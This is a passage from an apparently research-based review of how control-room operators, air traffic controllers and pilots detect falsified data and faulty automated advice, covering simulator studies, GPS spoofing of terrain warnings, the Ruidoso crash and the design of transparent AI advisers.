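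*The operator's role in cybersecurity* (Nystad, 2023) reports interviews with 20 operators and operational managers from four crews in the United States and Sweden. All four crews said they would question any abnormal indication, and three said they would first assume a technical failure. Two crews said failures in several unrelated systems would make them suspect another cause, and one mentioned a mouse pointer moving by itself. A careful attacker would avoid both signs, and the readings Stuxnet replayed would have produced neither.

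Assuming a technical fault is reasonable, because faults are far more common than attacks. The assumption matters less in the first minutes, because the crews would respond to a suspected attack much as they respond to a fault, by reporting it to the supervisor, following the existing procedures and bringing the plant to a safe condition. They had no procedures of their own for cyber incidents. The assumption matters more once repairs begin, because replacing a sensor does not correct a falsified signal.

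Nystad also had eight nuclear operators each work alone through four simulator scenarios with faults that could have been technical or malicious. The order of the scenarios varied between operators. Before the last two runs, the researchers warned each operator of a possible cyber incident. The warning did not significantly change the operators' ratings of their own workload, understanding of the situation or confidence.

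The operators' comments did change a little. Three operators raised concerns about a cyber threat on four occasions, all after the warning. One asked for a check to "make sure it's not a cyber security threat". This is suggestive at most, because even if the warning had no effect, there would be about a one in eight chance that all three spoke up only in the second half. The warned runs also always came last, when the operators had already seen two odd faults. Even after the warning, five of the eight operators apparently never raised the possibility. Because the faults were ambiguous by design, nobody can say whether the concerns were justified.

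Air traffic controllers, who direct aircraft from the ground, also depend on displays that someone could falsify. Nystad, Simensen and Raspotnig (2021), in *Investigating operative cybersecurity awareness in air traffic control*, tested five licensed controllers from Avinor, which runs Norway's airports. The four scenarios grew steadily stranger:

1. Normal traffic, with every system working.
2. A faulty radar in an unrelated sector, and one aircraft sending inaccurate data.
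3. Clearly wrong altitudes for three aircraft, and two others apparently on a collision course.
4. Aircraft jumping back to earlier positions, a duplicate aircraft, extra track lines, and finally a message and picture from the intruders on the radar display.

The controllers did not suspect an attack until the last scenario. By then their workload had risen, and they reported a poorer overview of the traffic and less trust in their systems. Once they suspected an attack, they began trying to make it possible for the aircraft to land without their help.

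This test probably understates how quickly controllers would respond at work. Simensen, Toppe and Jørgensen (2023), in *Lessons learned from performing cyber-security research on critical infrastructures*, explain that the controllers saw a series of still radar pictures and questioned people playing the pilots. They could not watch an aircraft's track develop, which is where a false position would look most unnatural. Because the scenarios came in a fixed order, the test also cannot show whether the controllers reacted to the evidence in the last one or to the accumulation of odd events. Still, three plainly wrong altitudes did not make any of the five think of an attack. Nystad attributes this to their having no experience of such events to compare them with.

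### Unnoticed deception and general distrust

An earlier pilot at Halden found a drawback to warning operators about attacks. Nystad (2020), in *Humans in incident response*, describes a simulated attack on the system that controls turbine pressure. The attack raised the reactor pressure while freezing the pressure measurements so that they looked normal. The rising pressure would eventually open the safety valves and shut the plant down.

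In a small pilot study, *What happens in a control room during a cybersecurity attack?* (Nystad, Katta and Simensen, 2020), the operator noticed that something was wrong from knowing how the reactor normally behaves, but did not suspect an attack. After being told there might be one, the operator began to doubt some of the other plant information. This was quite rational, because someone who can falsify one reading may be able to falsify others. The operators still brought the plant to a safe state with the existing procedures. Nystad, Katta and Simensen call the results preliminary, and the messages from the security centre were scripted.

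Warning operators about tampering may lead them to discount readings that are still true. If the crew of the reactor with the clogged strainer hears that someone may be tampering with the plant's data, they might reject the diagnosis of a drifted sensor. They might equally dismiss the reading of warm water leaving the jacket, which is the evidence that the diagnosis is wrong. If they trust nothing on the screens, they have no means of catching the false advice.

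A simple calculation shows when a warning is worth this cost. Let $q$ be the share of odd readings that somebody has falsified. Suppose a warning raises the share of falsified readings that the crew doubts from $h_0$ to $h_1$, and the share of true but odd readings that it doubts from $f_0$ to $f_1$. The warning does more good than harm if

$$\frac{\text{cost of believing a false reading}}{\text{cost of doubting a true one}} > \frac{1-q}{q}\times\frac{f_1-f_0}{h_1-h_0}$$

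For example, suppose a warning raises the share of falsified readings that a crew doubts from 10% to 60%, and the share of true readings it doubts from 0.5% to 10%. These figures are invented, since none of the studies measured them. If one odd reading in 1,000 is false, the warning is worthwhile only if believing a false reading does more than about 190 times as much harm as doubting a true one. If the security staff have found an intruder and one odd reading in ten is false, believing a false reading needs to do only about 1.7 times as much harm.

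A general reminder that attacks are possible is therefore hard to justify in a plant where nearly every odd reading has an innocent cause, unless a successful attack would be catastrophic and doubting a true reading would waste only a few minutes. During a transient, the crew may have only a few minutes to act. A warning based on evidence of an intrusion is much easier to justify, and it does less harm if it names the affected system, because the crew can keep using the others. Warnings can also be false, and a convincing fake report of tampering might be all an attacker needs to make a crew stop trusting its instruments.

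The dilemma is more serious in air traffic control, where dismissing a real aircraft as a fake could cause a collision. Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats*, consider this risk too high to leave the decision to a detection algorithm alone. Wang and Schultz (2025), in *Investigating Human Factors Engineering Integration in ATC Cybersecurity Resilience*, write that poorly designed automation can produce false alarms and mistrust, although they propose a framework and report no experiment.

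### Newer simulator work

*Cyberattack Scenarios for the Rancor Microworld Simulator* (Makrakis, 2022) describes a joint study by the University of Idaho and INL, meant to test directly whether operators can tell faults from attacks. Rancor is a simplified reactor simulator that people without a licence can learn to use. The researchers were adding software that could falsify its displays and start an attack at a preset time, along with a detection tool that participants could consult beside their computerised procedures. They planned the study for autumn 2022 but appear not to have published any results, so the question remains open.

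The newest results come from air traffic control. Eight Swedish controllers tried out an attack simulator in Malmö in February 2025, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European partnership for air traffic research. Hagl and colleagues report the outcome. The simulator falsified data from ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own position. It could introduce six faults, including a duplicate aircraft, a false altitude or speed, and an aircraft that appeared to stand still for a few seconds.

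Each controller did a practice run and then two scored runs of 25 minutes, with a short briefing before the first scored run and a training video before the second. Controllers earned 100 points for identifying an attack within a minute and fewer for slower answers. They lost 100 points for a wrong answer or for not answering within eight minutes. The researchers then weighted the scores by how hard each type of attack was to identify.

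Seven of the eight controllers improved, and the average score rose from −391 to −199, a significant difference. Hagl and colleagues acknowledge that the video, the extra practice or both could have caused the gain, since the study had no group without the video. The attacks also occurred at random, so no two runs were the same.

No controller had a positive score in either run, and the scores are oddly low. Hagl and colleagues say they divided each total by the number of attacks in the run. If an error loses at most 100 points, an average of −391 requires about four penalties for every attack. Either the controllers made many wrong reports, perhaps including reports about healthy aircraft, or the paper's description of the scoring is incomplete. The paper does not give the number of attacks caught or of false reports, so we can't tell whether training made the controllers better at spotting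 attacks or just more cautious about reporting them, which would have very different consequences for safety.

The controllers rated their own situation awareness above 4 out of 6 after both scored runs, despite their scores. But when asked how confident they were that they had correctly identified malicious aircraft, they averaged only 1.0 out of 4 after the first run and 1.9 after the second. Assessors who use self-ratings should therefore ask about the deception itself.

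The test also told the controllers in advance which attacks to expect, so it measured whether they could recognise an attack but not whether they would suspect one without a warning. One participant said it is hard to stay vigilant at work for something that almost never happens. Simensen and colleagues report that EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic management, added cyber scenarios to its full-scale simulators in late 2022, so more realistic tests may follow.

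### How to run a stronger test

A better test has to measure both unnoticed deception and needless distrust, which takes four kinds of run.

| | Displays are true | Displays are falsified |
|---|---|---|
| **No warning** | How well the crew handles the fault itself | How often the deception goes unnoticed |
| **Warning of a possible attack** | How many true readings the crew doubts | How much the warning helps |

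The Sandia pilot had no runs in which the crew was warned. The Halden study of eight operators had runs with and without a warning, but its faults had no known right answer. Every kind of run needs a right answer that is set before the crew arrives.

The number of crews needed depends on what the assessor wants to learn. A plant with six crews can show each of them one falsified display. If all six miss it, the true share of crews that would miss it is probably at least 54%, which is enough reason to make changes. If none misses it, the true share could still be as high as 46%, so that result offers little reassurance. Testing whether a warning helps takes many more crews. To have an 80% chance of showing that a warning raises the share of crews who notice from 20% to 60%, researchers would need about 23 crews with the warning and 23 without, so several plants would have to pool their results.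 With the minimum of three operators per crew that Adams and colleagues recommend, the study would need about 140 operators.

The order of the runs matters because a crew that has caught one false display will look for the next. Half the crews could have true displays in the first accident and false ones in the second, and the other half the reverse, with the order of the two accidents also varied. Each crew then works with both kinds of display without repeating an accident, and practice favours neither kind. The runs with a warning should come after these. When some crews receive the warning, the others should get a routine message about something else, so that the effect of the warning can be separated from fatigue or experience. Adams and colleagues also suggest a full day of simulator practice beforehand and recruitment material that does not hint at the purpose.

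For every run, the assessor should list the true cues that remain. In the strainer example these might be the jacket-water temperature, a gauge on the vessel and a scripted report from a researcher playing a colleague in the plant. Youngblood and Le Blanc proposed scenarios in which the attacker knows more and more about the process, to find the point at which operators can no longer use the remaining indications to expose the deception. Removing the cues one at a time would find this point and show how many independent readings a plant's crews need. A run with no true cue left tests the safety system rather than the crew. The falsified readings should be ones that an attacker could realistically reach, and some should drift slowly, as the false pressurizer level did.

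Studies should measure what the crew did and said, with ratings only as a supplement. Useful measures are the time from the first contradictory cue to the first spoken doubt about the false reading, any action that only the false reading would justify, the procedure the crew chose, and the number of true readings it rejected. Assessors should record suspicion of an attack separately from noticing a wrong reading. To judge whether the crew helped keep the plant safe, they can simulate each accident once with nobody at the controls. If the core stays cooled anyway, core cooling cannot distinguish a good crew from a deceived one. A better measure is then how far the plant was from the safety limit when the crew or the protection system first acted.

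Adams and colleagues recommend rewording the interview questions so that they don't prompt a diagnosis, because crews would not normally diagnose at that stage. This would match how operators work but discard the best evidence of whether they noticed the falsified information. It seems better to ask crews after the last run which readings they stopped relying on and when, and to compare their answers with the recordings. Half the crews should have an advisory system that receives the same falsified data, because confident advice that agrees with a false display may make crews slower to doubt the display.

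## Learning from false satellite signals in aviation

Airline pilots, unlike most control room crews, now regularly encounter false data. Aircraft find their position largely from satellites, and transmitters on the ground jam or imitate the satellite signals. The resulting false positions reach the system that warns crews of high ground. This is probably the largest real-world case of corrupted data feeding safety advice. The warnings come from fixed rules, so the case is evidence about warnings that crews can understand, not about advice from machine learning.

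### From a false position to "pull up"

Satellite signals are weak by the time they reach an aircraft. Jamming covers them with noise, so the receiver loses its position and the crew usually gets a failure message. Spoofing sends counterfeit signals that the receiver accepts, so it calculates a wrong position. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, considers spoofing the greater danger. Its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that crews take longer to detect spoofing and sometimes get no cockpit warning. Jamming also tends to come before spoofing and leaves the receiver more vulnerable to it, according to the GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024), a group of pilots, manufacturers and other experts convened by the flight operations network OPSGROUP.

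A modern terrain warning system combines two functions. The basic one uses a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground by bouncing radio waves off it, and needs no satellites. The look-ahead function uses the aircraft's satellite-derived position and altitude to locate it on a stored terrain map, and warns the crew of high ground ahead.

Suppose an airliner is cruising over the sea at 11,000 metres, and false signals place it 300 metres above sea level beside a mountain range. The look-ahead function finds a slope ahead on its map and sounds a "pull up" warning. The software has followed its rule correctly, so this is a systemic failure in Skraaning and Jamieson's sense. The crew can still work out that the warning is false, because no mountain on Earth reaches 9,000 metres.

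The workgroup warns that when pilots set the flight computer to ignore the satellites, they protect the computer's own position but not the terrain warning or the weather radar, which receive the satellite data separately. False data can also disrupt the aircraft's clock, its transponder and its text link with controllers.

Some backups for satellite navigation also depend on satellites. An inertial system calculates position from the aircraft's own movement, but it can adopt a false satellite position if the crew aligns it at an airport where spoofing is occurring. Automatic tuning of ground radio beacons may fail because the software uses the satellite position to check the beacon's location. A bulletin from the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference and Signal Manipulation* (2026), reports that interference is also affecting systems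 that nobody had recognised as dependent on satellites. The federation suspects that false data travel through poorly documented connections between systems.

A receiver can remain faulty after the false signals stop. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases. The workgroup reports that a receiver can look normal and fail later, because spoofing may have contaminated its settings. In most cases, it says, only a hard reset guarantees the receiver's integrity. It therefore tells crews to expect false terrain alerts on the approach to their destination, which on a long flight could be hours after they left the spoofed area. The aircraft is then low and may be near real mountains, so the crew can no longer dismiss a warning as impossible.

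### How often it happens

The best figures come from IATA's flight data programme, which collects flight recordings from more than 300 airlines and other operators, so the figures do not depend on pilots filing reports. The 2021 figure covers only August to December, and the 2025 figure is provisional.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights | 28.1 | 30.9 | 39.9 | 56.1 | 57.1 |

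The 2025 rate was about one signal loss for every 18 flights, 43% above the 2023 rate but only 2% above the 2024 rate. These rates include losses from any cause, such as solar storms or reflections. IATA was still developing a measure of spoofing in February 2026, so the figures for spoofing itself come from reports.

Airlines reported 193% more spoofing incidents to IATA's incident database in 2025 than in 2023, according to its release on the 2025 safety report (IATA, 2026). Reports of jamming rose 67% over the same two years. The spoofing figure covers only one kind of interference, and recorded signal losses are a better guide to interference as a whole.

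An earlier IATA figure is hard to reconcile with this one. According to Nairametrics' *Aircraft navigation system disruptions surge by 175% in 2024* (2025), IATA's director general, Willie Walsh, said spoofing incidents had risen 500% between 2023 and 2024. If both figures came from the same series, reports would have halved between 2024 and 2025. Reports may have fallen that much, or IATA may have changed which airlines contribute data or how it defines an incident. Spoofing reports were clearly more common in 2025 than in 2023, but the trend since 2024 is unclear.

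Other counts vary with reporting rules. The training company FlightSafety, in *GNSS Interference a Growing Threat in the U.S*, cites an average of 900 spoofing reports a day worldwide, a figure it attributes to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in June 2025. If each report came from a separate flight, that would be a little under 1% of commercial flights. India requires its airlines to report all satellite disruptions, and its ministry counted 1,951 cases in the two years to November 2025, according to GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference*.

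Authorities often learn of interference only from such reports. AVweb's *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* describes a US Government Accountability Office audit that found the FAA has no defined ability to detect all interference in real time and can investigate only after someone reports an incident.

Nobody appears to have published a figure for how often spoofing sets off a false terrain warning, which is what an assessor would most want to know. IATA has proposed analyzing terrain warnings during arrivals and departures.

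### Obeying a false warning or ignoring a true one

A crew that obeys a false "pull up" warning at cruising height climbs steeply and unnecessarily, losing speed and possibly entering the path of another aircraft. After many false warnings, a crew may ignore a true one. IATA also lists the danger that interference will silence the terrain warning when the crew needs it.

These warnings are worth protecting. IATA attributes 16% of fatal commercial accidents between 2016 and 2025 to flying into terrain, water or an obstacle without loss of control. One such accident killed 48 people in 2025.

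The workgroup's solution is to switch off the part of the system that the false data affect, and only where a true warning is impossible. If the airline's procedures allow, crews inhibit the look-ahead function at cruising altitude. They set reminders to turn it back on at a particular place on the route rather than at a set time, because spoofing can also change the aircraft's clock. They should see normal satellite readings for a while, for example ten minutes, before they restore any settings.

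The remaining gap is a loss of cabin pressure over mountains, when the crew has to descend quickly with the look-ahead function off. The workgroup asks crews to plan for such a descent and review the safe altitudes before they enter the area.

On approach, crews should follow every basic warning immediately, because spoofing does not affect the radio altimeter. The advice on look-ahead warnings is less definite. Crews should agree beforehand how they will respond, including to a repeat warning on a second approach.

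Crews can be right to obey a warning that is probably false. Suppose, as an invented example, that after spoofing, false look-ahead warnings sound on one approach in 100 and true ones on one in 100,000. Only about one warning in 1,000 is then true. Crews should still obey if ignoring a true warning would do more than about 1,000 times as much harm as abandoning an approach unnecessarily. Losing an airliner would do far more harm than that. The choice is harder on the second approach, when the aircraft has less fuel and the same false warning will probably return.

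Crews who have heard hundreds of false warnings are unlikely to follow this calculation. As a safety net, IATA recommends ground software that compares the aircraft's pressure altitude with the minimum safe altitude and alerts the controller. IATA describes this as independent of satellite data, which is true of the altitude, but the software also needs the aircraft's position. Where controllers have no radar and rely on the position the aircraft broadcasts, a false position could mislead them too.

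### Pilots facing false data in simulators

In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) had 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 fly simulator scenarios with false data in three systems: the collision avoidance system, the ground proximity warning system and the instrument landing system, which guides aircraft to the runway by radio. In all three scenarios, pilots abandoned approaches, made avoidance manoeuvres or diverted. In 38% of cases, they switched off the attacked system entirely.

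Both harms therefore occurred with qualified crews, who reacted to dangers that did not exist and, in many cases, then gave up a protection that might have warned them of a real one. The 38% is not an error rate, because switching off a system that is plainly wrong can be sensible. But it suggests that pilots without a prepared response tend to go further than the workgroup's remedy of disabling one function for part of the flight. Nearly all the pilots (93.3%) thought simulator training on such attacks could be valuable, but the experiment did not test whether training improves their response.

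Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) later tested pilots with false navigation data in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*. They recruited 30 students at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida. Seven were beginners, 14 had a private licence and nine had a commercial licence or instructor rating. Each flew a simulated Cessna 172 through three scenarios.

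In one scenario, false distances and headings led towards the wrong airport. In another, a false heading led towards the wrong one of two parallel runways in poor visibility, and the displayed speed was too high. In the last, the displayed speed fell to zero soon after take-off. No alarm sounded, and the students had no controller to help them.

The pilots took 46.7 seconds on average to respond to the anomaly, which is quick for cruising flight but slow for an approach. At 80 knots, a Cessna covers about 1.9 kilometres in that time, and the last leg of the simulated approach was only 8.7 kilometres long.

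All the students seemed to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed, much as the nuclear crews and air traffic controllers in the earlier studies assumed a technical fault. Experienced students were more likely to try to contact someone by radio when unsure. They also had significantly fewer bad outcomes, which ranged from following the false data to nearly stalling the aircraft. Durieux and colleagues do not report how often each outcome occurred, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

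Experience may speed up the response, but the paper's statistical test provides no evidence that it does. Beginners took 52.3 seconds on average, the middle group 46.9 and the advanced group 42.0. The paper supports this trend with a test statistic of 221.9, which is extremely large for 30 people. Comparing the three average times with the numbers 1, 2 and 3 that label the experience levels gives exactly this value. Such a comparison shows only that the times in seconds are larger than the label numbers.

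The scenarios also differ from real spoofing. The paper's tables list the falsified speed as indicated airspeed, which aircraft measure with air-pressure probes, not satellites. Two of the three scenarios therefore resemble a probe failure, like the one on Air France 447, as much as a satellite attack. Because the software could not falsify the moving map, pilots could see their true position throughout. Every flight contained false data, so the experiment cannot show how often pilots would doubt true readings.

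Durieux and colleagues acknowledge several limits, including that one person judged the students' biases without a validated method. The study is useful mainly for its record of the students' first guess at the cause, because a pilot who suspects a broken instrument may not warn other aircraft or distrust the other systems that use the same signal. Neither simulator study tested the workgroup's main concern, a false terrain warning on approach some time after the spoofing has ended.

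### The Ruidoso accident

On 14 May 2026 an air ambulance hit a mountain near Ruidoso, New Mexico, while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. Both pilots and two flight nurses died. Investigators have not established whether the jamming contributed to the crash. The available record describes lost satellite signals, not false ones.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), the aircraft left Roswell at about 23:52 to collect a patient.

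| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:00:26 | The controller tells the crew they are 1,000 feet above their assigned altitude. The pilot reports that the aircraft has lost GPS and asks for a heading. |
| 00:01:17 | The controller telephones a supervisor to have the military stop jamming. |
| About 00:05 | The supervisor contacts the military. The aircraft's broadcast data return to normal at 00:07:34. |
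| 00:08 | The crew report seeing Ruidoso, and the controller clears them for a visual approach. |
| About 00:10 | The supervisor tells the military that it can resume jamming. |
| 00:15:26 | The tracker records its last position, about 75 metres from the point of impact. |

Mountains rising to 10,201 feet stood between the aircraft and the airport. The night was clear and moonless. The aircraft descended to about 9,400 feet, began to climb, and struck the slope at 9,950 feet.

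The crew's briefing included a notice of the jamming. They were flying by sight when they crashed, which made them responsible for avoiding the terrain. A separate tracking device recorded the aircraft's position by satellite throughout the flight, so the jamming did not stop every receiver on the aircraft from working. The NTSB does not mention a terrain warning, so it is unknown whether one sounded or whether the warning system was working.

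The fallback approach also had a problem unrelated to jamming. After losing GPS, the crew asked for an approach that depends on satellites, then changed to one that uses radio signals from the ground. The charts prohibit both approaches when the crew lack the local air-pressure setting for their altimeter, and the airport's automated weather service was out of order. The NTSB does not state whether the crew had the setting from another source.

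In *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane’s GPS system before it crashed* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WTOP, the retired airline pilot John Cox says that losing GPS should not lead to the loss of an aircraft, "so there's got to be more to it than that". He asks why anyone who could see the runway would fly into a mountain. On a moonless night, a pilot might see a town's lights but not an unlit ridge, though nobody has established that this happened.

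Some later statements go further than the evidence. Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), a US government safety bulletin from July, states that jamming "may have contributed" to the crew's loss of navigation capability, not that it caused the crash. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) describes the preliminary report as the first in which the NTSB has found jamming to be a factor, but the NTSB made no such finding. According to KANW's *New Mexico congressional delegation members demand info on military GPS jamming* (2026), Representative Gabe Vasquez said after an NTSB briefing that military technology "definitely had a role". That is a politician's statement, and AVweb's article on the audit reports that the inquiry is still open and has not determined a probable cause. Investigators expect to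 finish in 2027.

Todd Humphreys, a researcher at the laboratory who has taken part in tests at the nearby White Sands range, says that some tests there involve spoofing and that the army puts strong jammers around the edge to keep the false signals from misleading civilian aircraft. This helps to explain the jamming, although he was describing tests in general, not that night's. The army's reasoning matches IATA's view that a missing position is safer than a false one, which holds only if crews can manage without satellite signals.

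KANW reports that nearly 70 accounts in a confidential safety database since 2010 mention GPS jamming in New Mexico, and that several pilots complained of too little notice. The FAA points to its ground radio beacons as the alternative to GPS. On the night of the accident, three other aircraft also reported losing GPS, and one of them had difficulty identifying a beacon and needed extra help from the controller. If skills decay without practice, as Bainbridge argued, this kind of difficulty is to be expected.

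### What carries over to plants

Telling an advisory system to ignore a faulty sensor may leave the reading in a forecast or an alarm, just as removing satellite data from the flight computer leaves the data in the terrain warning. An assessor should therefore list everything else that uses each reading. IFALPA's experience suggests that drawings will not show every connection, so the assessor should also feed a false value into a test system and see what changes.

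Advice can also stay wrong after the reading is correct again. An adviser that averages the last few hours of data, or that has stored a diagnosis, could mislead the crew well after a technician has repaired the sensor. The assessor should find out how long the software keeps old data and whether operators can clear it.

The workgroup's rule for inhibiting warnings also suits plants. It allows inhibiting one function when a true warning is impossible, provided there is a reminder to restore it and an independent warning stays active. At the reactor with the clogged strainer, the rule would not justify silencing a high-temperature alarm during operation, because a true alarm is always possible then.

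The distinction between the two kinds of terrain warning is harder to copy in a plant's AI adviser. Pilots can learn that one kind depends on the radio altimeter and the other on satellites, because engineers wrote separate rules for each. A machine-learning adviser may combine a hundred readings in one diagnosis, and operators then have no simple way of knowing whether a suspect reading affected it.

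Pilots also often have better independent evidence than plant operators. They may have a pressure altimeter, a radio altimeter, ground beacons, a view outside and a controller with radar. A plant may have one sensor in the right place and no window into the vessel. The nearest equivalent to the controller is a colleague who can go and read a gauge on the equipment, which takes minutes.

The biggest difference between aviation and plants is how often false signals occur. Anyone with a strong enough transmitter can reach an aircraft's receiver, whereas an attacker usually has to get into a plant's network or onto its site. Airlines therefore see the same false signals on thousands of flights and can learn what they look like, while a plant may have no earlier case to compare a falsified reading with.

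## Designing advice, procedures and training so that errors are caught

Airline crews can learn in advance which terrain warnings a false satellite position affects. Plant operators rarely have such clear guidance, so the plant's screens, instruments, procedures and training have to help them catch bad advice.

Many experiments have compared ways of displaying advice, mostly with students and with advice the researchers had scripted. Developers have tested checking software on simulators, with few operators. Very little research seems to have been published on rules for rejecting advice in a control room, so the suggestions below about crew practice are mostly inferred from findings in earlier sections.

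### What to show beside the recommendation

The simplest screen shows only the recommendation. At the reactor with the clogged strainer, it would read "Temperature sensor has drifted; hold the feed steady". The crew can read that in seconds but has to look elsewhere for evidence. A more transparent screen also shows what the software is doing, why, and what it expects to happen.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a systematic review of 17 studies, found generally favourable results for agent transparency.

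| What the studies measured | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|
| Situation awareness (nine studies) | Better or unchanged |
| Mental workload | Higher in two studies, lower or unchanged in the rest |
| Judging the system's proposals | Three studies found that people accepted more right proposals and rejected more wrong ones, and one found no effect |
| Response time | Mixed, but more often faster |

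Twelve of the 17 studies used people without expertise in the task, and some had as few as ten participants. The studies also reported their statistics too unevenly for the reviewers to pool them.

The most relevant results come from three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators. In two of them, operators responded faster, noticed more deviations in the process and reported a lower workload when displays showed automatic activity next to the components concerned. They rated their awareness higher when spoken and on-screen messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed. In the third experiment, operators monitored automation that ran the whole plant. They noticed fewer deviations and made fewer checks when separate displays showed its activities, possibly because those displays drew their attention away from the process. The automation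 also differed from that in the other two experiments, so the separate displays may not fully explain the result. Still, it seems safer to put evidence beside the readings that operators already watch.

Researchers disagree about the average effect of transparency across studies. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) describes a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency greatly improved accuracy and made people depend more on the automation. Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

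Performance averaged over right and wrong advice also doesn't measure how well people catch errors. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions, with a recommendation from an adviser that was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the students also saw how the adviser had calculated its answer, and a missing symbol or wrong number could reveal its mistake. With this display, they accepted more of the right advice, decided faster and trusted the adviser more, but they did not reject more of the wrong advice.

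*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) found much the same. People were more inclined to agree with the adviser when they saw its full reasoning or could choose how much of it to see, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice. The 2024 paper also cites an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people rejected wrong advice less often when they saw more of the reasoning. This seems to conflict with van de Merwe and colleagues' statement that no study reported worse decision accuracy.

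The hypothetical crew described earlier followed 95% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice. If a fuller display raised the first figure to 98% and left the second unchanged, the crew would make 92.2 correct decisions out of 100 instead of 89.5. It would still be right in only four of the ten cases where the adviser is wrong.

Explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) examined tutoring decisions made with AI suggestions. On questions where the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestions made more errors than people who had no AI. With the AI's answer alone, tutors were wrong on 66% of those questions and people recruited online on 75.5%. One type of explanation made this over-reliance significantly worse, while highlighting words in the text had no notable effect. When the answer came with only written reasoning, tutors no longer had a detectable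 advantage over the online participants. Experts might therefore lose some of the benefit of their experience when advice comes with a fluent argument, though tutors with time to read are a weak guide to how operators would respond during a plant transient.

Stating how certain the adviser is helps only if the number would change the decision. Let $p$ be the probability that the advice is right, $C_w$ the cost of following wrong advice and $C_r$ the cost of rejecting right advice. Following costs $(1-p)C_w$ on average and rejecting costs $pC_r$, so an operator with no other information should follow only if

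$$p > \frac{C_w}{C_w + C_r}$$

If accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally harmful, the threshold for accepting advice is a 50% chance that it is right. In the vehicle experiment, the adviser labelled its advice "highly confident" when it was 90% sure and "somewhat confident" when it was 60% sure. Both figures exceed 50%, so students had no reason to reject advice based on the label alone. They still rejected more of the "somewhat confident" advice, both right and wrong, and the labels brought no overall gain.

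The same paper describes an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots dealing with icing were less prone to automation bias when they saw the system's changing confidence. In that experiment, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting it was a good rule.

In the reactor example, suppose that wrongly holding the feed is 20 times as bad as cutting it unnecessarily. The threshold is then 20/21, or about 95%. Advice to hold the feed that is 90% certain to be right falls below this threshold, even though 90% may look reassuring on a screen. A designer could show the threshold for each recommended action beside the certainty. Someone would have to estimate how bad each error would be, and the method fails if the stated certainty is too high.

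The most useful addition to the advice is probably a reading that would show it to be wrong. For a diagnosis of sensor drift, the screen could show that the water leaving the cooling jacket should be cooler than an hour ago, and where to check this. Engineers would have to write such a test for every diagnosis, and the test would fail for faults they had not foreseen or if the reading came through the same faulty equipment. None of the experiments above tested exactly this design. Its advantage over a general explanation is that the operator has to look at the plant to use it.

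*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a screen that gives operators much of the information they need to catch errors, but does not report a test with operators. The screen presents several possible diagnoses with their confidence levels, the variables behind each, whether the plant meets the conditions for entering the matching procedure, whether the signals appear valid, and how long remains before the reactor trips. Its main weakness is that the leading diagnosis fills a yellow panel, while the alternatives and the detailed signal checks appear only when the operator asks for them. If the leading diagnosis is wrong, a busy crew might never open the list that contains the right one.

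In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, a literature review for nuclear plants, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) suggest checking a language-model assistant's answers against plant records such as incident and condition reports. They also warn that a large amount of retrieved text can bury the important message.

### Showing advice before or after the operator's own judgement

An operator who sees the AI's diagnosis first may never form an independent view. Plants could ask for the operator's judgement before showing the advice, or first show the information needed to judge well. *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2024) reports a two-phase experiment on these ideas. The figures below come from an earlier account, *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023).

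In each phase, 90 people recruited online decided ten times whether a probe should try to land on Mars. Some first saw background information on satellite positions, dust storms and the angle of entry, and some of these also answered a question about each item. The others had no background information. Everyone then examined six charts of the planned descent, entered a decision, saw the computer's recommendation, and made a final decision. The computer was always right in the first phase. In the second, it was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather conditions.

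| Agreement with the computer | No background information | With background information |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 (always right), before seeing its advice | 60–85% | 80–95% |
| Phase 2 (60% right), before seeing its advice | 60–75% | 55–70% |

In the first phase, background information significantly improved people's own judgement. After they saw the advice, agreement was about 90% in every group, so the computer, which was always right in this phase, made up for the missing information. In the second phase, people with and without the information did not differ significantly before seeing the advice. On missions where the computer was wrong, those with the information agreed with it significantly less often in their final decisions, though their agreement fell only towards 40%.

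These results support giving people the information they need to judge for themselves, but they don't show that judging first is better, because every participant judged before seeing the advice. The information also included the weather, which determined when the computer failed, so participants had an unusually good chance of spotting the pattern. An assessor can do the same by showing the plant conditions in which an adviser is known to be weak, but plant staff will seldom know those conditions so exactly.

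Participants who had the information also reported more effort and mental demand, in a task without a time limit. Marking each chart as good, bad or doubtful was meant to make people process the evidence, but it brought no significant improvement and tended to make the task less pleasant.

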